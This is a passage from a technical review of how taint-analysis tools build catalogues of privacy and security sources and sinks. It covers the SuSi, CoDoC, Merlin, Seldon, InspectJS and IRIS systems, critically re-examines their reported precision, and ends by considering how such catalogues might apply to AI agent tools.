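Rasthofer and colleagues argued that the scores should carry over to the entire API because they had chosen the training methods at random. But they chose them from the permission map, where sources and sinks are much more common than in Android as a whole. Precision can therefore be much lower on the entire API, even if SuSi makes mistakes at the same rate.

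In the test without permissions, SuSi wrongly labelled 4.8% of the "neither" methods as sources or sinks. Almost all of the API's 110,000 methods are probably neither, so the same error rate would produce about 5,000 wrong entries. Rasthofer and colleagues reported in slides that SuSi's categorised sources and sinks made up about 7% of the API, or 7,700 methods, so nearly two thirds of the entries could be wrong. This is a rough estimate, since methods outside the permission map may be easier or harder to classify, but it shows that 92% precision in the test did not guarantee similar precision for the full list.

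The slides also show that 98% of the sources and 99% of the sinks were new compared with earlier lists. These percentages include any false entries, so they measure how much longer SuSi's list was, not how many genuine sources and sinks it found.

### New interfaces and new Android versions

Rasthofer and colleagues also tested SuSi on two interfaces outside the base Android system. Google Cast connects a phone to a television through a Chromecast device, and Google Mirror connects it to the Google Glass headset. Both handle personal data and are small enough for a person to check every method.

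| Interface | Sources: recall / precision | Sinks: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cast | 99% / 96% | 88% / 100% |
| Google Mirror | 97% / 100% | 94% / 100% |

These scores are mostly higher than those from cross-validation, and they come from code outside SuSi's training data. But the samples were small: Cast had only 18 sinks, of which SuSi found 16. Google also wrote both interfaces, so they may follow Android's naming conventions. The people who checked the results had also built the tool.

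The number of location sources in SuSi's lists jumped three times, with Android 2.3, 4.2 and 4.3, and Bluetooth sources also jumped with 4.3. NFC sources first appeared in 2.3, when Android added NFC support. The number of location sources fell slightly in some earlier releases, so an old list may contain methods that no longer exist. Cross-validation gave about the same results for each version, but the counts come from SuSi's own output and include its mistakes.

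In principle, anyone could run SuSi again after each Android release, and Samhi and colleagues did so for Android 11. But *Deserialization Gadget Chains are not a Pathological Problem in Android* (2025), a study of attacks that use stored program objects to trigger harmful code, describes a failed attempt to build SuSi for a recent release. The tool depended on an old version of FlowDroid that the researchers could not find. They instead used the sink list for Android 4.2, which matched 2,948 methods in their data, and added methods that Android's source code marks as needing a permission.

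Many researchers used SuSi's published lists without running SuSi themselves. Rasthofer (2017), in *Improving Mobile-Malware Investigations with Static and Dynamic Code Analysis Techniques*, cites tools that used the lists to detect malware, find privacy leaks and enforce security policies. An error in the lists could therefore affect many analyses.

### What SuSi misses by design

Even if SuSi classified every method correctly, it would miss some sources, such as callbacks, the functions Android can use to pass an app its location. Rasthofer and colleagues suggest handling callbacks separately, because Android defines them through a small number of documented interfaces that a person could check.

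Screen fields are harder to list because the same method can return either private or harmless data. An app calls `findViewById()` with an identifier, and the method may return a password field or a button with a fixed label. A catalogue entry for the method would treat both alike. By default, FlowDroid treats only password fields as sources. This misses anything private that a user types elsewhere, but treating every input field as a source can produce many false alarms. A file-reading tool for an AI agent raises the same difficulty, since it may return a public manual or a confidential contract depending on the path.

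Some methods are sources only under certain conditions. Rasthofer gives the example of a method that checks whether the phone has a SIM card and, if so, returns the card's serial number. SuSi cannot attach a condition to an entry, so it always treats such a method as a source.

SuSi also has to assign a single label to a method that both reads and sends data. To train a separate class for such methods, Rasthofer and colleagues would have had to label almost all of them by hand.

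New kinds of data also require human work. SuSi may recognise that an unfamiliar method reads from a shared resource, but it can only assign the method to an existing category. If a new phone had a blood sugar sensor, someone would have to create a category for health data, label several examples and perhaps add features that distinguish them. Until then, SuSi might put the methods that read the sensor under "no category", where a privacy tool could ignore them.

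## Why did learned lists fail on methods they had not seen?

Samhi and colleagues built CoDoC to get rid of the many false entries in SuSi's lists. They expected a classifier to recognise private data more reliably if it could use each method's documentation and complete code. In cross-validation, 82% of CoDoC's source labels were correct. But when the team ran CoDoC on the Android framework and checked 100 of the sources it listed, only 10 were correct.

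### How CoDoC classifies a method

The team labelled 1,015 methods as training examples, of which 231 were sources, 130 were sinks and 654 were neither. They took 39 of the sources and 35 of the sinks from earlier research. Almost every method picked at random from Android would have been neither, so they found the rest by running SuSi on Android 11 and judging whether methods on its source and sink lists were sensitive sources, sinks or neither.

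CoDoC converts each method's code and documentation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and classifies the method from those:

1. Code2Vec, a neural network for source code, turns the code into a syntax tree and combines the paths between the tree's leaves into 384 numbers. The team trained it on Android's own code, since a version trained on ordinary Java would not know terms such as `Activity`.
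2. Sentence-BERT, a language model for comparing sentences, turns the documentation into 768 numbers. The documentation is often short, with a median of 32 words.
3. Two small neural networks reduce each embedding to 128 numbers.
4. Another network takes the combined 256 numbers and chooses source, sink or neither.

Code and documentation both helped. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier identified 33 sources from documentation alone that it missed from code alone, and 25 from code alone that it missed from documentation alone. For sinks, the numbers were 14 and 4.

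The team compared CoDoC with SuSi by ten-fold cross-validation. They retrained SuSi on their own labels because its original training examples used a definition of sources that ignored privacy. The table gives precision and recall in percent.

| Class | CoDoC | SuSi, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 82 / 88 | 83 / 85 |
| Sinks | 93 / 87 | 86 / 71 |
| Neither | 95 / 93 | 89 / 91 |
| Weighted average | 91 / 91 | 87 / 87 |

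CoDoC's clearest advantage was in finding sinks. The two tools were almost equally good at identifying sources, which requires a judgement about privacy. The documentation and newer machine learning had therefore brought little improvement on sources even before the tools were tested on unfamiliar methods.

### Checking the lists by hand

CoDoC can only classify methods that have both code and documentation. The team extracted 46,034 such public methods from the Android framework, and CoDoC's final lists contained 15,105 sources and 1,061 sinks. If the source list were right, about a third of those methods would return private data.

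Samhi and colleagues read the code and documentation of 100 randomly chosen methods from each list. They found that 90 of the sources did not return private data and 56 of the sinks did not send data out of the app. With a sample of 100, the true precision of the source list probably lies between 5% and 18%, far below the 82% from cross-validation.

Some entries in the CoDoC and SuSi lists were clearly wrong. One "source" was the Bluetooth method `describeContents()`, which always returns 0 according to its documentation. One "sink" was a function that rounds a decimal number to a whole number.

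CoDoC had to skip the 18.6% of methods that have no documentation. The team considered this share too small to explain the poor results. The skipped methods also can't explain the wrong entries, because they never reach the lists.

### How much does rarity explain?

Sources made up 23% of CoDoC's training examples but are much rarer in Android, so precision should fall for the same reason as with SuSi's full list. If π is the share of methods that are sources, r the recall and f the share of non-sources that the classifier wrongly lists, then

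precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Samhi and colleagues did not calculate how far precision should have fallen for this reason, but their figures allow a rough estimate:

- **Error rate.** A recall of 88% means that CoDoC found about 203 of the 231 labelled sources. With a precision of 82%, it must also have wrongly listed about 45 of the 784 other methods, so f is about 5.7%.
- **Share of sources.** If 10% of the 15,105 listed sources are genuine, the list contains about 1,510 real ones. At 88% recall, the 46,034 methods would include about 1,720 sources, so π is about 3.7%.
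- **Expected precision.** Putting these values into the formula gives 37%.

Rarity alone would therefore have cut precision from 82% to about 37%, so something else must account for the rest of the fall to 10%. The number of wrong entries also suggests another cause. At the error rate from cross-validation, CoDoC would have wrongly listed about 2,500 methods as sources, but the hand check implies that it wrongly listed about 13,600, or 31% of all non-sources.

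The estimate depends on a sample of only 100 methods, but the gap remains across the plausible range. The predicted precision would be 23% if the list's true precision were 5%, and 53% if it were 18%. The calculation also assumes that CoDoC still found 88% of the sources. If it found fewer, sources are more common than estimated, and their rarity explains even less of the low precision.

The same method gives a different result for sinks.

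| | Sources | Sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples | 23% | 13% |
| Estimated share of framework methods | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Precision in cross-validation | 82% | 93% |
| Precision expected from rarity alone | 37% | 52% |
| Precision in the hand check | 10% | 44% |

For sinks, the difference between 52% and 44% is within the margin of error. Rarity could explain nearly all of the fall if CoDoC's recall for sinks was as high as it was in cross-validation.

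### Where the training examples came from

The extra errors on sources probably have to do with how the "neither" examples were chosen. All 654 came from SuSi's source and sink lists, so SuSi had mistaken every one for a source or a sink. CoDoC never trained on a method that SuSi had correctly rejected, although such methods make up most of Android. It learned to tell real sources from methods that only resemble them, and the differences it relied on may not help it classify ordinary code that handles text or draws windows.

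Samhi and colleagues acknowledge that the methods SuSi rejected would probably have been more representative. They did not retrain CoDoC with such methods, so the explanation remains untested. The test would take fairly little work, because about 95 of every 100 methods drawn at random from the framework should be "neither" examples.

SuSi's original training set had a different bias, because its random sample came from the permission map, which left out nearly 90% of the API. Rasthofer and colleagues hand-checked SuSi's output only for the two Google interfaces and did not check a random sample of its main Android list.

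Cross-validation cannot reveal either bias, since the test methods come from the same collection as the training methods. In 2019, a user wrote to a mailing list for the analyser FlowDroid after running SuSi on a newer Android version with the old training labels, surprised to get 89% precision and recall. Arzt (2019), in *A question about the precision of taint analysis in Flowdroid*, replied that the old labels might still work reasonably well because Android's coding style had changed little. That may be so, but the 89% was measured on old labelled methods that still existed in the newer version, not on methods that Google had added since.

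### What perfect agreement between labellers meant

Two members of the CoDoC team labelled the methods from SuSi's lists. One started at the top of each list and the other at the bottom. They then checked each other's labels together and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of labels that match and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. They reported a kappa of 1, which means that they did not disagree on a single label.

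Kappa is useful when two people label the same items without seeing each other's answers. Here each labeller reviewed the other's decisions before they calculated kappa, so the result shows that they accepted each other's labels, but not that they would have chosen the same ones independently. Samhi and colleagues credit their clear definitions for the agreement, but also write that sensitive and non-sensitive values were sometimes hard to tell apart.

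A later survey suggests that independent labellers would have disagreed, particularly about sources. In *DamFlow*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues (2025) asked 43 graduate students to label 100 Android methods as source, sink or neither. They drew 50 methods from the whole API and 25 each from SuSi's source and sink lists. Each method's agreement score was the number of students who chose the most common label minus the number who chose any other, divided by the total. The average score was 70% for methods most often labelled "sink", 66% for "neither" and 28% for "source".

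These scores are lower than the shares of students who agreed. A score of 28% means that 64% chose the most common label, and a score of 70% means that 85% did. The students had less practice than the CoDoC team, so experts might do better. Even so, the gap between sources and sinks suggests that labels for private data depend more on who assigns them than labels for sinks do. A classifier that reproduces two researchers' shared judgement can score well in cross-validation even if other people would label the methods differently.

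### How little the lists had in common

CoDoC and the retrained SuSi learned from the same labels and had similar scores, so their lists should have looked alike. The table shows how many of CoDoC's entries also appeared on SuSi's lists for the same Android version.

| CoDoC compared with | Shared sources | Shared sinks |
|---|---|---|
| SuSi, retrained | 4,598 (30% of CoDoC's) | 79 (7%) |
| SuSi, original training | 6,947 (46% of CoDoC's) | 203 (19%) |

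The original SuSi shares more entries with CoDoC partly because its lists are much longer. SuSi can also list methods without documentation, which CoDoC excludes, so some of SuSi's entries could not have matched any of CoDoC's.

The overlap in sinks shows that recall fell as well as precision. According to the hand check, about 44% of CoDoC's 1,061 sinks, or roughly 470, were genuine. The retrained SuSi listed at most 79 of those, so it missed at least 83%, compared with 29% in cross-validation.

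Samhi and colleagues also examined whether the tools made the same mistakes. They collected 100 wrong sources and 100 wrong sinks from each tool and checked whether the other tool had listed them too. CoDoC repeated 26 of the retrained SuSi's wrong sources and 18 of its wrong sinks, while SuSi repeated 6 of CoDoC's wrong sources and none of its wrong sinks. They concluded that neither tool was better overall.

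These counts are less reliable than the random check, because the researchers browsed the lists until they had 100 wrong entries. If only about 1,510 of CoDoC's sources are genuine, at least 3,000 of the 4,598 shared ones must be wrong. That would be more than a fifth of CoDoC's wrong sources, compared with 6 of the 100 collected entries. A list of only the sources both tools agree on would then have a precision of about a third at best.

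### The effect on 500 apps

A wrong entry does no harm if apps never call the method it lists. To measure the practical effect, Samhi and colleagues ran FlowDroid on 500 popular Google Play apps, once with each tool's lists.

| Lists | Sources | Sinks | Reported flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | 15,105 | 1,061 | 71,211 |
| SuSi, retrained | 12,082 | 1,010 | 3,410 |
| SuSi, original training | 25,369 | 5,913 | 153,558 |

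The original SuSi lists produced an average of 307 reports per app, compared with 142 for CoDoC's lists and 7 for the retrained SuSi's. List length explains little of this difference, since the retrained SuSi had 80% as many sources as CoDoC but produced less than 5% as many reports.

Most of the difference came from `StringBuilder.toString()`, which accounted for 72% of CoDoC's flows. Apps call this method to turn assembled pieces of text into a single string. Ordinary taint rules already mark a string built from private data, but listing the method as a source marks every other assembled string too, including error messages and web addresses. A nearly identical method, `StringBuffer.toString()`, accounted for about 8% of the flows. Deleting those two entries would have removed about 57,000 flows and left about 14,000.

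The retrained SuSi had no such dominant entry, and its most common source accounted for only 10%. The researchers checked the entries involved in its flows and found that most were wrong, as with the original SuSi. They did not measure how many real leaks each list caught, so the retrained SuSi's low total may also reflect missed leaks.

### The 80% figure and its source

Samhi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that SuSi's source list produced a false-positive rate of almost 80%. They attribute it to a 2019 study by Luo, Bodden and Späth, *A Qualitative Analysis of Android Taint-Analysis Results*. That study contains no such figure, and it tested FlowDroid's default list of 47 sources and 122 sinks, not SuSi's output.

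In that study, Luo and colleagues ran FlowDroid on 2,000 apps published between 2016 and 2018. It reported 28,176 flows in 1,022 of them. The researchers sampled the most common combinations of source and sink and noticed that some of the sources never returned sensitive data. For example, `obtainMessage()` creates an empty message. One researcher then reviewed the documentation of all 47 sources with an experienced Java developer. They judged 11 inappropriate, and these 11 had caused 7,767 of the flows, or 28%.

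Mistakes in the list, together with errors in FlowDroid's tracking, made at least 31% of the flows false. The study reports a rate of 88% for one combination of source and sink, but it attributes those errors to the tracking. FlowDroid's maintainers confirmed the mistakes in the list and removed the faulty entries. By then, at least nine published papers had relied on the faulty defaults.

The misattribution may come from a misread sentence. The CoDoC paper quotes the 2019 study's statement that the sources behind certain false positives "are actually inappropriate", but omits a clause identifying them as FlowDroid's default sources. Alecci and colleagues, four of whom had worked on CoDoC, repeat the 80% figure.

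They also provide better evidence for the same criticism. They ran FlowDroid on 500 apps, using SuSi's sources and the 130 sinks that the CoDoC team had labelled by hand. Of 96 reported flows drawn at random, 88 (92%) were irrelevant to privacy, and a second set of 500 apps gave the same result. Not all of these flows came from wrong catalogue entries, because the researchers also counted a flow as irrelevant if it carried private data that such an app would normally send. Still, the tests measured SuSi's source list directly, and they support the claim that most of the resulting alarms are useless.

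### Can supervised learning recognise private data?

Samhi and colleagues conclude that supervised learning is unlikely to link a single method to an idea as abstract as privacy, even with more and better training data. In their experiment, two classifiers failed when trained on these particular examples. They did not try a training set that resembled the framework, so the claim about better data goes beyond the experiment.

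The results for sinks also count against privacy as the main explanation. The definition of a sink does not mention privacy, yet 56% of CoDoC's sinks were wrong. Privacy may well have added to the errors, since outside the training examples CoDoC's error rate rose about fivefold on non-sources but only slightly on non-sinks. The survey of students also suggests this. But the unrepresentative "neither" examples could have produced the same pattern.

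Context is a more serious obstacle, because the same data can be private in one app and unremarkable in another. A weather app needs the user's location and a calculator doesn't, so no single label for `getLatitude()` suits both. Alecci and colleagues therefore replaced the source list with a tool, DamFlow, that starts from the 130 sinks and follows data backwards to whichever Android methods it came from. It reports only flows that are unusual for the type of app. The best version reported 4,632 pairs of source and sink in 500 apps, compared with 16,043 for FlowDroid with SuSi's sources. The share of sampled flows that were clearly relevant rose from 2% to 12%, but 85% were still irrelevant.

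The definition that Rasthofer and colleagues used for SuSi requires only that data be non-constant and come from a shared resource, not that it be private. A method that returns the name of a network service may therefore be a correct entry even if nobody considers the name private. But SuSi was wrong even by its own definition to list a method that takes the integer value of a fraction, because that method reads nothing from a shared resource. The defence based on SuSi's definition also doesn't apply to CoDoC or the retrained SuSi, whose training labels did follow a definition of sensitive data.

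The lists may still be useful as candidates for people to review. Arzt, who worked on both SuSi and CoDoC, advised the mailing-list user to name only the sources of interest. He estimated that a few dozen, or perhaps a few hundred, normally apply to one app, and doubted that FlowDroid could finish in a realistic time with thousands. At one method a minute, a person could check all of CoDoC's sources and sinks in about seven working weeks, compared with 19 for the 46,034 methods CoDoC started from. The shorter review would find roughly 1,510 genuine sources and 470 genuine sinks. The sink list is a much better starting point because its 1,061 entries would take about 18 hours to check and nearly half would be worth keeping.

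Reviewers could also start with the entries that cause the most alarms, as the two string methods show. Neither approach recovers methods that the classifier left out. Alecci and colleagues found that SuSi's list lacked `getCountry()`, which returns the phone's country setting, although Rasthofer and colleagues had reported that SuSi classified it correctly in Android 4.2.

The CoDoC team in effect used SuSi for this kind of review when they labelled its output. Of the 941 methods they kept from its lists, 30% were real sources or sinks, about six times the estimated share in the framework. That work produced most of the 130 sinks that DamFlow later used. But if CoDoC's list contains about 470 real sinks, those 130 cover at most 28% of them, and DamFlow cannot detect a leak through any of the others.

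## Can entries be inferred from program behaviour, documentation or a language model?

SuSi and CoDoC classified each method separately, from its code, name or documentation. A method can also be classified by how programs use it. If developers in many projects clean a value before they pass it to a certain function, that function is probably a sink. Researchers have used such patterns to extend catalogues since 2009, and later systems use a language model to label functions directly. Most of this work is about finding untrusted sources in web applications, so it doesn't require the judgement about privacy that made CoDoC's labels hard to assign.

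### Roles inferred from the flow of data

Livshits, Nori and colleagues, in *Merlin*, a 2009 paper from Microsoft Research and the IMDEA institute, set out to complete the list of an existing analyser. Their method depends on sanitisers, functions that make untrusted data safe, for example by escaping characters that a browser would otherwise run as code. They assumed that most code is secure, so most paths from a source to a sink pass through a sanitiser. Merlin applies the assumption in four steps:

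1. A static analyser draws a graph of the program, in which each node is a method and each arrow shows data passing from one method to another.
2. Merlin selects candidates by type. A method that returns text could be a source, one that takes and returns text could be a sanitiser, and one that takes text without returning any could be a sink.
3. For every potential source, sanitiser and sink along a path, Merlin adds a rule that the outer two are unlikely to be a real source and sink if the middle one is not a sanitiser.
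4. It combines the rules and calculates how probable each role is for each method.

A rule for each complete path would match the assumption more closely, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, while the number of triples grows at most with the cube of that size.

The rules can conflict. Suppose data flows from `ReadData1` through `Prop1` and `Cleanse` to `WriteData`, and Merlin already knows that the first is a source and the last a sink. The triple rule then favours making both middle functions sanitisers. Another rule makes two sanitisers on one path unlikely, because programmers rarely clean the same data twice. No assignment satisfies all these rules, so Merlin treats them as probabilities. If an assignment gets a factor of 0.9 for each rule it satisfies and 0.1 for each it breaks, the weights are:

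- both are sanitisers: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
- only `Prop1` is: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081
- only `Cleanse` is: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081
- neither is: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

The weights add up to 0.252, so each function is a sanitiser with a probability of 0.162/0.252, or 64%. Merlin separates such cases by favouring functions that lie mostly on paths from sources to sinks. In the example by Livshits and colleagues, `Cleanse` also receives data from a harmless reader, so this rule favours `Prop1`. Merlin does not use the functions' names, which would have suggested `Cleanse` instead.

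The team tested Merlin on ten business web applications with CAT.NET, a Microsoft analyser whose own list had 111 entries. They classified the new entries as correct, unclear or wrong.

| Role | Inferred | Correct | Unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 114 | 67 | 40 | 7 |
| Sanitisers | 81 | 25 | 25 | 31 |
| Sinks | 186 | 75 | 62 | 49 |
| Total | 381 | 167 | 127 | 87 |

Livshits and colleagues give an error rate of 22%, which does not count unclear entries as errors. Precision is 77% if all the unclear entries belong on the list and 44% if none do. Even CAT.NET's developers could not settle many of these cases. Merlin also inferred 13 entries for a tiny program with no starting list, and Livshits and colleagues described them all as correct. But three of the eight sanitisers among them decode web text, which reverses escaping and would not normally make input safe.

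CAT.NET originally reported 89 vulnerabilities, 43 of them false. With the 167 entries confirmed as correct, it reported another 342. The team confirmed 322 of these, although 277 of those were in a single application. The new sanitisers also removed 13 of the old false reports. The paper's final false-positive rate of about 1% covers only the new reports. Including the remaining old ones, 33 of 418 reports were false, or 8%. People had removed the wrong and unclear entries before this test, so these results apply to a reviewed list. Livshits and colleagues did not measure how many sources and sinks Merlin missed.

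### The same idea as linear constraints

Merlin analysed one application at a time, whereas Seldon, a 2019 system for Python, learns from many programs at once. It does this by replacing Merlin's probabilities with linear constraints, which a computer can solve at a much larger scale. Seldon learned almost 7,000 roles from fewer than 300 labelled entries and over 210,000 candidates. Its estimated precision was 67%, which would mean about 4,700 correct entries.

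Balbi (2023), in *Mejorando taint analysis para JavaScript con grandes cantidades de código*, a thesis on adapting Seldon to JavaScript, writes out the constraints. Each function gets a score between 0 and 1 for each role. If data flows from a source a through a sanitiser b, at least one of the places it reaches afterwards should be a sink:

src(a) + san(b) ≤ snk(c₁) + … + snk(cₖ) + 0.75 + ε

Here c₁ to cₖ are the possible sinks, and ε is an error term that allows a program to break the rule but penalises it. Under similar constraints, a sanitiser followed by a sink should have a source before it, and a source and a sink should have a sanitiser between them. The solver minimises the sum of the errors plus λ times the sum of the scores. The λ term discourages the solver from giving every function a role.

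*InspectJS* (Dutta, Lahiri and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case that fits the constraint. A web server reads a token from a request, calls `replace()` on it and uses the result in a database query through `findOneAndUpdate()`. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, already classified the request as a source. It also classified `replace()` as a sanitiser here, because its result is always plain text and so can't contain the special operators that would let an attacker rewrite the query. CodeQL did not list `findOneAndUpdate()` as a sink.

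With three nodes, the calculation can be done by hand. The source and the sanitiser each have a score of 1, and x is the unknown sink score of `findOneAndUpdate()`:

- The source and sanitiser should lead to a sink: 1 + 1 ≤ x + 0.75 + ε₁, so ε₁ is at least 1.25 − x.
- The sanitiser and sink should follow a source: 1 + x ≤ 1 + 0.75 + ε₂, so ε₂ is at least x − 0.75.
- The source and sink should have a sanitiser between them: 1 + x ≤ 1 + 0.75 + ε₃, so ε₃ is also at least x − 0.75.

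No error can be negative. As x rises from 0 to 0.75, the first error falls by the same amount and the others stay at zero. Above 0.75, the sum of the second and third errors rises faster than the first error falls, so the best score is 0.75 for any λ below 1. With λ = 0.1, the total being minimised is 1.25 at x = 0, 0.575 at x = 0.75 and 0.85 at x = 1, excluding the constant contribution of the two known scores.

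The same server code also prints the token to a log with `console.log()`, which is not a sink for this attack. With two possible sinks, the first constraint requires only that their scores add up to 1.25. The solver can give the database call 0.75 and the log 0.5, or the reverse, with the same objective value. Which call scores higher therefore depends on other code, and if enough projects log values after cleaning them, Seldon can wrongly learn that logging is a sink.

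Seldon also needs to recognise the same function in different projects. It might describe the database call as `mongoose.Model.findOneAndUpdate` or just `findOneAndUpdate`. The short form matches more code, but unrelated functions with the same name then get the same score.

### Reviewing the predictions

Dutta and colleagues built InspectJS to suggest missing CodeQL sinks to an engineer, who would decide which to keep. InspectJS scores candidates with a version of Seldon's method, then compares the code around each candidate with the code around known sinks. It averages this similarity with the original score, which should lower the score of a logging call that resembles no known sink.

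For each of three kinds of vulnerability, the team trained InspectJS on 90 JavaScript projects and ran it on ten others. An experienced CodeQL engineer, one of the paper's four authors, then labelled every predicted sink that CodeQL did not already cover.

| Vulnerability | Predicted new sinks | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal: an attacker chooses which file the program opens | 4,611 | 56 | 1.2% |
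| Cross-site scripting: an attacker's code runs in a user's browser | 10,504 | 436 | 4.2% |
| NoSQL injection: an attacker alters a database query | 1,473 | 187 | 12.7% |

These figures can't be compared directly with Seldon's 67%. InspectJS counts each place in the code, so a single bad function name can produce hundreds of wrong predictions. For path traversal, 1,982 of the 4,611 predictions came from names that each accounted for more than a fifth of the total. The test also left out every sink CodeQL already covered, which may have removed the easiest ones. The flow evidence still narrowed the search considerably, as the ten projects contained 992,035 possible path-traversal sinks before InspectJS applied it.

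To save the engineer time, Dutta and colleagues' InspectJS can hide predictions with low scores or very common names, and when the engineer rejects one prediction, it can remove others in similar code. With a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, reviewing the path-traversal predictions would take 523 steps and lose none of the 56 correct sinks. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would cut the work to 55 steps but lose eight of the sinks. For NoSQL injection, the same change would reduce 243 steps to 43 and lose 117 of the 187 correct sinks. The team chose the cut-offs using the same data, so a new project would probably need more work or lose more sinks.

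Outside experts checked 20 predictions for each kind of vulnerability and agreed with the engineer on 57 of the 60. This is limited evidence that the engineer's judgements were reliable, because two people who rejected almost every prediction would also agree almost every time. In all three disagreements, the outside expert accepted a cross-site scripting prediction that the engineer had rejected. A sample of 20 is small, but three such disagreements suggest that the 4.2% figure for that category may be much too low.

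In a second experiment, the team measured missed alerts by giving InspectJS an old version of CodeQL's list and testing whether the tool's predictions would produce the alerts that a newer, hand-written version added. On average over three runs, the predictions recovered 46 of 58 alerts for path traversal, 14 of 15 for cross-site scripting and 267 of 303 for NoSQL injection. The cross-site scripting result comes from only about four projects per run. The predictions also produced roughly 1,900, 400 and 720 alerts, respectively, that the newer list did not, though some of these may have been real vulnerabilities that the newer list missed.

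Balbi reports recall of around 80% in an automatic evaluation on about 700 programs and four kinds of vulnerability. Tests like these measure recall against a hand-written list, so a sink missing from both that list and the learned one does not lower the score.

The suggestions were noisy, but they improved CodeQL's widely used list. Its maintainers accepted three sets of changes from the InspectJS team, including one that added `findOneAndUpdate()`. *Inference for Ever Changing Policy of Taint Analysis* (2024) describes another system that combines mined candidates with human labels, used to maintain lists at industrial scale. The paper argues against training an ordinary classifier because so few of the available functions belong on the lists. The system instead starts from known entries, looks for functions with similar names and uses, and repeats the search as people label the results.

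### Tests and documentation

A library's behaviour when it runs can also help to identify sources and sinks. *Extracting taint specifications for JavaScript libraries* (2020) presents a technique for doing this automatically. According to Dutta and colleagues, the technique relies on the libraries' existing test suites, so it can miss any source or sink that the tests don't reach. InspectJS tends instead to identify sources and sinks wrongly, because it considers uses that may be unrelated to security.

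Documentation can describe behaviour that the code doesn't show, for instance when a library function calls a component written in another language. *Automatic Model Generation from Documentation for Java API Functions* used documentation to write simplified versions of 326 functions in 14 common Java classes, then used them to analyse Android apps. A static analyser can follow data through these versions more easily than through the originals, but they don't identify which functions are sources or sinks. For example, documentation may explain precisely how a function joins two pieces of text without indicating whether either is private.

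*DocFlow*, by Tileria, Blasco and Dash, extracts taint specifications for the catalogue from software documentation. CoDoC also used documentation, but most of the sources it listed were wrong.

### Labels from a language model

IRIS, a system for Java, asks a language model which library methods are sources and which are sinks. It inserts the answers into templates for CodeQL, which searches the program for data-flow paths from sources to sinks. The model can draw on what it learned about a library in training, so IRIS doesn't need a large collection of programs that use the library. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) reports that IRIS also filters the paths CodeQL finds.

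*Less Is More* (2026) reports that IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 vulnerabilities in CWE-Bench-Java, a set of vulnerable Java projects, while CodeQL alone found 27. IRIS also produced fewer false alarms. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it still helps separate the effects of labelling and filtering. A filter can only remove reports, so the additional vulnerabilities must have come from the new labels. The filter may have caused the reduction in false alarms, so the reduction does not show that the labels were more precise than CodeQL's own.

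Later systems use language models for other parts of the work:

- **Labels and path checks.** Artemis combines a model's judgements about tainted data with a detailed analysis of program paths, to find servers that an attacker can trick into sending requests. LATTE applies similar reasoning to compiled programs.
- **Checking reports.** LLift examines reports about the Linux kernel that ordinary analysis has left unresolved.
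- **Writing the analysis.** KNighter generates new checkers for Linux, and QLCoder writes complete CodeQL queries.

All of QLCoder's queries compiled, and 53.4% succeeded on CWE-Bench-Java. The success rate measures whether the whole query works, so a failure may be unrelated to the query's sources and sinks. *Less Is More* reports that QLCoder did worse when its agent could compile and run queries without restriction, because the agent overused that ability. The paper cites this as evidence for giving a model a narrow task, such as choosing labels for a conventional analyser to use, but notes that no work on these systems had compared different levels of model involvement under controlled conditions.

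*vEcho* (2026), which presents a competing system, argues that IRIS gives the language model too narrow a role. IRIS considers each path in isolation and does not learn from confirmed vulnerabilities or false alarms. A person who discovers that one wrapper around a database call is dangerous would look for similar wrappers elsewhere, but IRIS cannot. In vEcho, a language-model agent directs the search and treats the static analyser's reports as leads.

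JavaScript makes labelling harder because its public registry holds so many libraries. *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection* introduces SemTaint, which uses several language-model agents to address this problem. A model's training data probably covers popular public libraries better than a company's internal ones, so a good score on open-source projects may not carry over to private tools.

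### What each route needs and how researchers checked it

The table compares the routes by their inputs and by the checks described above. CoDoC represents classification from code and documentation.

| System | Main inputs | How researchers checked it | Did the check cover missed entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | compiled program, preferably with a starting list | people judged all 381 new entries | no |
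| Seldon | fewer than 300 labels and a large body of code | estimated precision of the learned roles | not in the 67% figure |
| InspectJS | existing list and projects that use the libraries | an engineer judged 16,588 predictions, then the team compared old and new lists | yes, relative to the newer hand-written list |
| CoDoC | 1,015 labels, source code and documentation | people judged 100 listed sources and 100 listed sinks | no |
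| IRIS | language model, method information and a static analyser | count of vulnerabilities found on a benchmark | indirectly, through missed vulnerabilities |

Merlin, Seldon and InspectJS label a library using only code that calls it, so they don't need the library's source code. This is useful when the library is closed-source or written in another language. But they can infer little about a function that few programs use.

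The precision figures in these studies measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the studies. Merlin's 44% to 77% is for new entries on a list for web applications, Seldon's 67% is for roles, and InspectJS's 1% to 13% is for places in code. IRIS's total of 55 vulnerabilities depends on its labels, its filter and CodeQL's tracking together. A catalogue could also gain many correct entries without helping to find more vulnerabilities, if programs never use the new sources and sinks together.

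All the checks also depended on people, either to judge the entries or to write the reference list. Classifying entries can be harder than the one-word labels suggest, and Merlin's reviewers could not decide on a third of its entries. But an untrusted source may be easier to identify than a private one, because a reviewer can judge whether an outsider controls the data without deciding how sensitive it is.

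### Which inputs exist for agent tools

An agent's developer may have the source code of a tool that runs on the same machine, but often lacks the code of a tool on a remote server. Where code is available, ordinary taint analysis can examine it. The *taint analysis* documentation for mcp-scan, a scanner for MCP server code, lists tool parameters as a high-risk source because a user controls them. It rates file contents as medium risk and database results as low risk, since outsiders usually don't control database contents.

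Those ratings describe risks to the server, so they can't serve directly as a catalogue for the agent. A tool's parameters carry data from the agent to the server, which makes them a source in an analysis of the server and a possible sink in an analysis of the agent. A database result that poses little risk to the server may be confidential information that the agent must not leak.

Usage-based inference seems better suited to remote tools because it does not need to see their code. Seldon learned from repositories of programs that called the functions it was labelling. An agent's model chooses its calls at run time, so the corresponding evidence is in the run logs, which record each tool call with its arguments and results. Using logs instead of repositories creates several problems that did not arise in the experiments on ordinary code.

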